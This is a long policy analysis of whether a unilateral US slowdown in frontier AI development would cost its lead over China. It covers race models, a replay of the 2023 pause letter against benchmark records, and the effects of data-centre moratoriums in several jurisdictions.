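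In Gan's model, a leader that falls behind can still finish first. In one scenario, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes after about a year, but then has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and is first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. This result depends on the leader's compute growing throughout the pause. It also leaves out anything the follower could do with its better models during the two years it is ahead.

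Whether the leader keeps its lead and whether the danger falls are separate questions. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. When both countries race at full speed, his scenario carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe worldwide. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers that risk to 29 percent. The lower figure also depends on the assumption that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example by a defensive intervention.

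If the follower races, a monthly risk ceiling and an age limit on the models used in AI research both lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the worldwide risk. They slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and have highly capable models but less knowledge of how to make them safe. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety work avoid this problem because they spread the delay over the whole period. A government that considers only a rule's effect on domestic companies could therefore choose one that makes the world less safe.

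### Limits on research compared with delayed releases

ChinaTalk's analysis applies the evidence on diffusion to two policies the United States might adopt alone. It concludes that slowing down would threaten the US lead less than many people think.

The first policy limits what companies put into research, such as compute or AI systems that automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect. China is also short of the chips it would need to take advantage of the slowdown.

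The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. If US companies halved their research compute, they would lose one doubling, or 3.25 months of their lead. Their remaining eightfold advantage would be worth 9.75 months before distillation. Distillation would reduce that lead to about 4.9 months if it still recovered half the gap, or to 3.25 months if it were still worth a fourfold increase in compute.

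A tenfold cut would be much riskier. The AI Futures Project's example of fixed shares is a cut of about that size, leaving 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. A cut that large would reduce the American advantage to 1.6 times, or about two months, and distillation could remove most of the rest. The outlook is better in Gan's model, where research at a tenth of the usual compute would still run at about a third of full speed, well above the follower's 13 percent. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more likely to hold under moderate limits than under strict ones, unless the United States also prevents distillation.

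Under the second policy, companies keep developing models at full speed but hold them back longer for safety testing. If they wait an extra six months before each release, American customers get each model six months later, but so do the Chinese laboratories that want to copy it. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, counting unreleased models, to hold or even widen. The gap between public models would probably narrow at first, because Chinese companies could keep improving theirs while they waited for the next American release. A government watching only public models might then think the policy was failing.

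Delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it addresses a different danger from the first policy. It also doesn't prevent theft or stop staff from taking knowledge of unreleased models elsewhere.

### Why the lead might not survive

Critics of a unilateral slowdown can challenge the claim that Chinese progress is mostly borrowed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and that Chinese laboratories make genuine innovations. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If Chinese laboratories' own research is stronger than Gan assumes, they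 would catch up sooner with a leader that halted.

Epoch AI doubts that better ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Testing ideas takes compute too, and American companies can copy Chinese innovations, especially when the models are open. Many Chinese-origin AI researchers also work in the United States. Of 100 who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

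Chinese laboratories might also change how they work if they had no new American models to follow. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was that copying can close a gap but makes it hard to pull ahead. A long American pause would give other companies the same reason to invest in original research. Gan's model doesn't include this response, so it may overstate how long a halted leader would stay ahead.

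In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up much sooner, so the American advantage depends on keeping China short of chips, which is difficult. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Huawei got about 3 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Together, the dies provide as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei has also developed its own network for linking chips, which carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that Chinese hardware is catching up.

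China's domestic chip production is still small, and only about 16 percent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. Analysts cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* think Huawei's systems may fill part of the gap by 2027 but expect Chinese models to fall further behind before then. Chinese chip production probably couldn't change the outcome during a pause of several months, but it might during a pause of several years.

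For now, Chinese companies depend more on foreign chips than on domestic ones. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The largest source is chips rented in overseas data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

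The November rule on overseas data centres could matter more. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas compute. But some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and US officials will decide case by case. An American pause could also make more chips available to China. 80,000 Hours argues that American companies will buy the chips kept from China because they are short of capacity. If a pause reduced American demand, that argument would be weaker, and suppliers would have more reason to seek Chinese customers.

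The simplest objection to slowing down is that the lead is too short to allow it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Under Gan's model, this limit seems too strict if the follower relies on diffusion, but how much further the leader could slow down depends on two uncertain numbers. The table shows how many months a follower would need to catch a halted leader in the constant-speed version of the model.

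| Lead when the leader stops | No diffusion | Half of follower's progress from diffusion | 80 percent from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 months | 7.0 | 9.7 | 14.1 |
| 9 months | 9.0 | 12.5 | 18.1 |

With a seven-month lead, the United States would still be ahead after a six-month halt, however much of China's progress came from diffusion. With a four-month lead, it would fall behind unless diffusion supplied well over half of that progress. Both leads are within the range of recent estimates. China could also catch up sooner than this, because its compute would keep growing.

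A pause could also shrink the American lead without ending it. Epoch AI thinks the lead could grow over the next two or three years without a pause, because American companies are building far more data centres and can use the best models to speed up their own research. If the lead would have grown from seven months to ten, but a pause reduced it to four, the pause would have made it six months shorter. It's uncertain whether four months would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needs to be, nobody gave a clear answer.

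## A six-month pause in 2023, replayed against the record

More than three years of model releases have followed the open letter of March 2023, so it's possible to estimate what the pause would have changed. The estimate depends mostly on whether any company would have had to stop a training run and how Chinese laboratories would have responded.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange this quickly. Laboratories would use the time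 to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit.

Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The letter called for a narrow pause, though many people took it as a call to stop all AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause applied to a very small number of developers and did not cover other research or products already on sale. The institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation in a training run. It also claimed that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

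No pause followed. Six months later, work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

### Whether anyone would have had to stop

OpenAI was the most obvious target, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. That period ran to November, well past the end of the proposed pause. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, wrote that September in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter proposed to pause, and that it did seem to be on pause. He guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that it didn't want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a weak model.

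Estimates of training compute suggest that few other companies would have had to stop. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Two of the larger models released during the six months, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the Emirati model Falcon-180B, each took less than a fifth of that. The earliest models with estimates clearly above GPT-4's are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from the summer of 2024.

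Google is the most likely exception. It announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, so it was probably preparing or training large models when the pause would have been in force. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for either model or for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which came out that February. A pause might therefore have stopped a training run at Google but none at OpenAI.

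A common objection in 2023 was that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large training runs. The letter would have allowed that preparation to continue. The pause could therefore have delayed later American models by anywhere from zero months, if no company had a large run to stop, to six months, if all frontier work had stopped and nobody had made up the time.

### What would have happened to the American lead

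On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.6 on 29 February 2024. The exact date GPT-4 was overtaken is uncertain because the two scores are well within each other's error ranges, the index has no score for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, and it dates Gemini 1.5 Pro by a version released in May 2024. But the top American score probably changed little during the proposed pause or for some months afterwards.

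Chinese laboratories did not catch up in those six months. At the end of the period, the best Chinese model on the index scored about 100, and Alibaba's Qwen-14B raised that to 112 within days. These models were all below the letter's limit, so Chinese laboratories could have obeyed it without changing their plans. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The institute's claim that others couldn't catch up in six months was therefore right for 2023, at least for as long as the pause would have lasted.

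The effect on later years is less clear. The table is this report's own calculation from Epoch AI's scores and release dates, not a result Epoch AI has published. It shows the best American score minus the best Chinese score on the days three strong Chinese models came out. The last two columns show what the gap would have been if every American model after GPT-4 had come out three or six months later and the Chinese dates had stayed the same. A negative number means China has the better model.

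| Date and new Chinese model | US lead as it happened (index points) | US models three months later | US models six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 | +1.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 20 January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 | +3.0 | −2.9 | −7.0 |
| 25 July 2025, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | +2.2 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

The pause would hardly have mattered in May 2024, because GPT-4 was already out when it would have begun. By January 2025, even a three-month delay would have given China the best model. OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.3, came out in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1. A three-month delay would have moved o1 to mid-March, so R1 would have held the record for about eight weeks. With a six-month delay, o1 would have arrived in June, and Chinese models would have been ahead from the release of DeepSeek-V3 in late December until then.

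These figures show the American lead near its low points, because each measures it on the day of a strong Chinese release. They are imprecise, since the error ranges for o1 and R1 overlap.

Assuming a constant six-month delay is also too pessimistic if laboratories make up lost time. Under the recovery formula and growth rates from Gan's scenario, a complete six-month halt in research from March 2023 would have delayed o1 by only about two months. R1 would then have held the record for about four weeks. OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, would have arrived by early June, in time to keep the United States ahead in July.

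### If Chinese models had slipped too

Holding the Chinese dates fixed assumes that Chinese laboratories would have made the same progress without the American models they learned from. That is hard to believe of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models only four months before R1. If a pause had delayed them from September 2024 to March 2025, DeepSeek would have had no released example to follow and would probably have needed longer.

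If American models had come six months late and Chinese ones three months late, the best American model on 20 January 2025 would have been Gemini 1.5 Pro and the best Chinese one Qwen2.5-72B. The United States would have led by 3.1 points then and by 3.0 points in July. Both leads are at least as large as the real ones.

Part of that result comes from timing, because a three-month slip moves R1 and Qwen3 past the dates in the table. The United States would still have lost three months of its lead. Gan's constant-speed model implies a smaller loss by the dates in the table, because the leader regains most of its lead within a year of restarting. If the pause ended in September 2023, that recovery would come by September 2024, before any of the Chinese releases that threaten the lead in the table.

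American laboratories could therefore have briefly lost the lead in early 2025, but this is far from certain. It would have happened only if the pause had stopped real work in 2023, American laboratories had made up little of the lost time afterwards, and Chinese laboratories hadn't needed American examples.

### What would have happened to investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about the same in 2023. Their spending rose to well over $200 billion in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025. These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud services as well as AI. A pause in 2023 would have come before the steep rise in spending.

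The pause could still have delayed that rise. If everything the four companies spent after it had come six months late, they would have spent about $125 billion less by the end of 2025. That is half the difference between the 2025 and 2023 totals, assuming spending was even within each year. With a three-month delay, the shortfall would have been about $60 billion. This would look like lost investment in figures that stop at 2025, although every project would still have gone ahead.

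Some commitments depended on models that didn't exist yet. In September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) cited the deal as evidence that the letter had worked more like a starting gun. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, scores 119 on Epoch AI's index, well below GPT-4, so Amazon was paying largely for what Anthropic would build next. If a pause had ended on schedule that month, Anthropic could have used the money to train its next model. A pause with no clear end would have made the deal much riskier.

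Other spending depended less on future models. Companies needed chips and data centres to serve customers already using GPT-4 and similar systems, and the pause proposed in the letter wouldn't have restricted that use.

The claim that a pause would delay investment is easier to defend than the claim that it would cause a permanent loss, partly because of what happened in 2023. The best available model hardly improved for more than eleven months, yet investors did not abandon AI, and spending rose sharply the following year. This evidence is only suggestive, because investors in 2023 expected better models soon and no law prevented their development. A legal ban might have frightened investors more than a slow year did.

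A permanent loss would be more plausible if companies tended to cancel chip orders and building contracts after a late model rather than reschedule them, or if investors moved their money out of AI for good. It would also be more plausible if the pause were likely to be extended. Investors could reasonably have worried about an extension, because the letter asked for "at least" six months and the government moratorium it proposed had no end date.

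### How supporters and critics judged the letter later

Some of the letter's best-known supporters did not expect it to bring about a pause. Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). His company xAI later trained Grok 3 with about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*).

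By that standard the letter did well, but the argument depends on public concern eventually leading to limits on development. The evidence a year later was mixed. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, listed a US executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union's AI Act. None of these measures stopped a training run. Aguirre acknowledged that companies had sped up and were making "vast investments in infrastructure", and he concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

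Marcus later slightly regretted signing the letter because people kept misreading it as a ban on all AI research. He thought a moratorium was out of the question in the near term because too many people stood to make money from AI. His argument assumes companies won't give up expected profits for safety. Events in 2026 only partly contradict him. OpenAI paused some of its work that August after a series of security incidents, but neither it nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later postponed its main training run for six weeks, far less than the six months the letter had proposed.

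The disagreement about China was more fundamental. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn’t happen here". But Chinese laboratories were too far behind in 2023 to take the lead during a six-month pause. The objection would have been stronger in 2025, when the gap was a few index points.

Tegmark called the problem of competition with China "overhyped". He argued that the Chinese government had already restricted its technology companies more than the United States had, and wouldn't let them build anything that could threaten its control. Aguirre similarly pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow AI releases. Both arguments assume that a government that controls what companies release will also limit what they train. The record so far gives little support for that assumption,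 since the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose from 112 in September 2023 to 145 in July 2025 while the approval process was in force.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem, meaning that each company would be reluctant to stop unless the others did too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said it was "not plausibly implementable". Both assumed that no company could trust its rivals to stop. The letter did call for a verifiable pause that included everyone, but it didn't explain who would check or how. Altman's testimony suggests that the immediate cost to OpenAI would have been small, so agreement may have been easier to reach in 2023 than it would be now, though companies would still have needed some way to know that Google had stopped.

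Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. If he was right, developers should have become less willing to support a slowdown, yet many employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 statement in favour of pacing. They may have changed their minds because of what newer models could do, but the 2023 letter had not permanently turned them against the idea.

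## Where investment goes when building is halted

A ban on data-centre construction applies only within one county, state or country, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 was meant to bind every AI laboratory at once. A developer whose project is halted can try to build it elsewhere in the same country or abroad, wait until the halt ends, or cancel it. How much investment a country loses depends on how the halted projects divide among these options.

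### How the four fates add up

Suppose a state halts planned data centres that would draw 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Developers build 60 percent of that capacity in other states and 10 percent abroad, delay 20 percent until the halt ends, and cancel 10 percent. These percentages are invented. The table shows how much less capacity there would be than without the halt.

| Who lacks the capacity | During the halt (MW) | After the deferred projects open (MW) |
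|---|---|---|
| The state | 1,000 | 800 |
| The country | 400 | 200 |
| The world | 300 | 100 |

During the halt, the country lacks the 100 MW built abroad, the 200 MW on hold and the 100 MW cancelled. Once the deferred projects open, it still lacks 200 MW. The world keeps the capacity built abroad, so it permanently loses only the cancelled 100 MW. An opponent's claim that the ban stopped 1,000 MW and a supporter's claim that the country lost 200 MW could both be true.

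The table assumes that relocated projects open on time, which is optimistic because a new site needs land, permits and a grid connection. If the 600 MW built in other states opens a year late, the country loses 600 megawatt-years of capacity. Deferring 200 MW for a two-year halt loses 400 megawatt-years. A country can therefore lose more capacity from relocation than from deferral, even though every relocated project gets built.

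Relocation can also hide a loss when other states are short of power, because a project that moves may take a grid connection that another data centre would have used. Suppose a halt affects 1,000 MW of projects, and 600 MW of them move to other states. If they displaced 200 MW of other construction there, the country would lack 600 MW during the halt instead of 400 MW. Tracking only the original projects would miss the additional 200 MW.

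When building is halted, investment doesn't move in exact proportion to data-centre power capacity. A company can install chips it has already ordered in a different building, but it can't move a half-built substation. If a domestic company owns a data centre built abroad instead, the country loses the construction spending but the company keeps the computing capacity.

The shares depend heavily on how large an area the ban covers and how long it lasts. A developer shut out of one county may find a site in the next. A national ban, like the one in the federal bill, leaves no domestic alternative, so the 600 MW would have to be built abroad, postponed or cancelled. Developers have more reason to wait out a short halt, because finding and preparing a new site could take longer than the halt.

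### What happened in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

In 2019, Singapore temporarily stopped releasing state land for data centres and paused their development on existing state land. Data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020, and the island has little spare land. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but continued to limit new capacity. Its first round of approvals, in 2023, gave four applicants about 80 MW in total. Developers could still finish projects approved before the pause, so capacity continued to grow. It was roughly 1,000 MW around the time the pause ended, according to market estimates, and more than 1,400 MW in 2024, according to the government.

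Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300 MW, according to the research firm DC Byte, including sites still under construction or only planned. Operators marketed Johor as overflow space for Singapore, so some of this growth was relocated from there.

It is hard to say how much of Johor's growth came from Singapore's pause. Most of the growth came after the pause had formally ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere. Johor also had cheap land and power, Malaysia sped up approvals, and US export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips outside China. The pause could divert only the data centres Singapore would otherwise have built, and Singapore's shortage of land and power limited that number. If Singapore would have approved another 300 MW without the pause, for example,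 then at most 300 MW of Johor's 1,300 MW of growth came from the pause.

Dublin's halt came through limits on grid connections. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to assess data-centre applications by whether the local grid had spare capacity and whether the applicant could supply its own power or cut its use when asked. The grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that new data centres in the Dublin area were unlikely to get a connection before about 2028.

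Data centres' electricity use kept rising anyway. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, they used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024. Existing centres were filling up, and developers with earlier connection agreements could still build. Annual growth in data centres' electricity use slowed from about 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2024, as one would expect if the limits were starting to work. But local councils also refused some projects in those years, and high energy prices after 2021 made servers more expensive to run in Ireland.

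In December 2025, the regulator adopted a policy that allows new connections again. New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition period, meet 80 percent of their annual electricity use from new Irish renewable projects. Some projects that Dublin's limits held back may therefore have only been delayed, though they would cost more per megawatt.

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019. About a year later, they replaced the stop with rules that steered new centres to designated areas and limited their growth. In February 2022, the Dutch government temporarily banned very large sites (over 10 hectares and drawing 70 MW or more), except in two places in the north of the country. It later made the restriction permanent. Capacity around Amsterdam kept rising because operators could use permits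 they already had.

The best-known Dutch cancellation is hard to attribute to the national ban. Meta dropped plans for a huge campus at Zeewolde in the summer of 2022, a few months after the ban. But the town council had approved Meta's plans before the ban, opponents of the project had since won local elections, and the national parliament had objected to the sale of state land for the site. Meta might have given up even without the ban.

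Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam restricted data centres largely because power or land was running short, and those shortages would have held back construction even without a ban. Comparing them with places that had plenty of both would therefore overstate the bans' effect. The cases also show that projects that already have permits or connection agreements keep a region growing for years after a halt begins, so a count taken soon afterwards will understate the eventual effect.

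### The American measures of 2026

Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in the United States. Its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

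Governor Janet Mills supported a temporary moratorium in principle. She said in her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data centre at a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. The project was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. If the developers had moved it to New Hampshire, Jay would have lost the whole project, even though the country would have lost little or nothing.

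New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July, directing the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing permit applications for data centres that can draw at least 50 MW. The order covers new sites and expansions, but only where the application was incomplete on that date, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

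New York's pause is narrower than the statewide moratorium many people call it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that the order doesn't prohibit construction. It holds up certain state environmental permits but doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs none of those state permits can go ahead. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline.

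The 20 MW threshold also mentioned in accounts of New York's policy comes from a separate bill, A11560, which the legislature passed in June. The bill would stop the environmental agency for one year from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 MW or more. Projects already under construction would be exempt, according to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. The executive order has no such exemption, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains, so each measure covers some projects that the other does not.

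The bill would also make large data centres pay for all the grid upgrades they need and for any rise in electricity prices their demand causes. Those rules would outlast the one-year ban and could lead a developer who would have waited to cancel or move instead. The bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (WXXI News, 2026).

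Texas, where far more developers want to build, paused two kinds of approval. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded by suspending its first group study of large power users and its approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, a pause that ended on 16 November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

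ERCOT is due to report on the audit by 10 December. Until then, a project can get a permit to build but may be unable to connect to the grid. In August, state regulators expected the audit to delay 250 to 300 projects for several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. The halt could also return in a stricter form, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

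Local bans are more common than state ones. More than 100 communities have adopted moratoriums, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), and a county in Maryland adopted a two-year one in July. Statewide bans had been proposed in about 15 states by June, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). A Georgia bill would stop local governments from permitting any data centre until December 2028. One town's ban probably loses the country very little investment, since developers have thousands of other towns to choose from, but the loss grows as more places with spare power ban construction at the same time.

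### Whether projects have moved

Critics of New York's order predicted that it would drive investment out of the state, as WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported on the day Hochul signed it. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a project from New York to another state in the five months since. That is a short time for a developer to give up one site, secure another and announce the move, so the lack of known moves doesn't show that developers are staying.

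The clearest example from Texas is a project that resumed at its original site. Soon after the eight-week permit pause ended, the environmental regulator issued an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans at Starbase, its base in South Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause can't have delayed the project by more than eight weeks. However, SpaceX had an unusually strong reason to stay, and a developer with no ties to the area might have looked elsewhere.

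Other Texas projects barely stopped. In October, the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that some construction permits related to data centres were still going through. The regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

A grid pause also does little to stop data centres that generate their own electricity. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the data centres developers are actually building in Texas have their own power and a customer already signed up. He mentions a plant that Chevron is developing to supply Microsoft without using the grid. A developer facing a ban on grid connections may find it easier to change the power source than to move to another state.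 This should not be counted as relocation, because the investment stays in the same state.

Duplicate applications make it hard to tell whether a halt has caused a project to move. Developers often ask for power at several sites and build at only one. Texas now requires them to disclose duplicate requests within the state, but not applications in other states, such as Ohio. Suppose a company has applied in both New York and Pennsylvania and withdraws from New York after the order. It may be relocating a project, or it may have preferred Pennsylvania all along. To tell which, an analyst would need to know where the company would have built without the order.

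### What the totals for blocked investment count

Estimates of blocked investment run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the widely quoted ones come from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition and is funded by the research company 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years. Projects worth $18 billion were blocked and projects worth $46 billion were delayed (Exponent, 2025), so almost three quarters of the total was for projects that had not been stopped for good.

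The $156 billion figure covers projects "blocked or delayed" in 2025 alone amid local opposition, moratoriums and lawsuits, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, which also gives the total as $152 billion on the same page. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (2026) reports that developers cancelled 31 of the 48 affected projects and delayed the other 17. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, nearly as much in value as in all of 2025.

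Quaglione (2026), in *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*, says local opposition has led developers to cancel at least $85 billion worth of projects over three years, but the figure is hard to check because he doesn't say who counted them. Heatmap Pro, a data service, found that local opposition led to at least 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six the year before, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

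| Who counted | Period | What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to early 2025 | Blocked and delayed | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 31 cancelled, 17 delayed | At least $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | At least 25 cancelled | At least 4,700 MW |
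| Not named by Quaglione | Three years to July 2026 | Cancelled | At least $85 billion |

The rows can't be added together, because the periods overlap and a project delayed in 2025 could appear again in 2026. Reports that repeat the figures also tend to describe delayed projects as blocked. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) says in its headline that opponents "successfully blocked" the projects, but its text says they blocked or delayed them. A Taipei Times editorial against a national moratorium uses the $156 billion figure more carefully, for "potential investment" that opposition has impeded.

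Even a perfect list of cancelled projects would not measure lost investment, because some would never have gone ahead. Requests for grid power in Texas suggest how speculative such plans can be. Developers there have asked for more than 474,000 MW, about 90 percent of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record demand. When ERCOT, the grid operator, sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 66,400 MW in its top tier and 127,900 MW in a second tier. It excluded 302,200 MW, or about 61 percent of the capacity it sorted, from its first group study. The excluded projects could still go ahead later, but the chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the demand "will not actually come here."

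Announced values also usually cover several years of work and may include chips, which construction statistics leave out. Data-centre construction in the United States was running at $50.7 billion a year in April, according to an analysis cited by the University of Florida. Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter is more than two and a half times that, so it can't be the amount by which spending fell in those three months.

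A rough calculation using three invented assumptions shows how far the 2025 total of $156 billion might shrink. If the 48 projects were all the same size, the 31 cancelled ones would account for about $101 billion. If developers rebuilt 60 percent of that elsewhere in the country, the national loss would be about $40 billion. If half of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway, that would reduce the loss to about $20 billion. The delayed projects would add a temporary loss.

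The published totals could also be too low. Data Center Watch adds up only the values that developers have disclosed, and no count includes projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. Active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so developers may increasingly avoid some places without announcing it. The count also doesn't show that opposition caused every loss. Data Center Watch called it a frequent factor in its first report, and a project that faced protests might also have lacked a customer or a power supply.

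### Jobs and the choice of location

Advocates of data centres promise many jobs, which are often what people living near a proposed site care about most. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, whose research the Brookings article summarises, tested those promises with data on about 1,500 American data centres and county employment records from 2003 to 2024. They compared places that got a data centre with the locations of 52 projects that developers announced and then cancelled.

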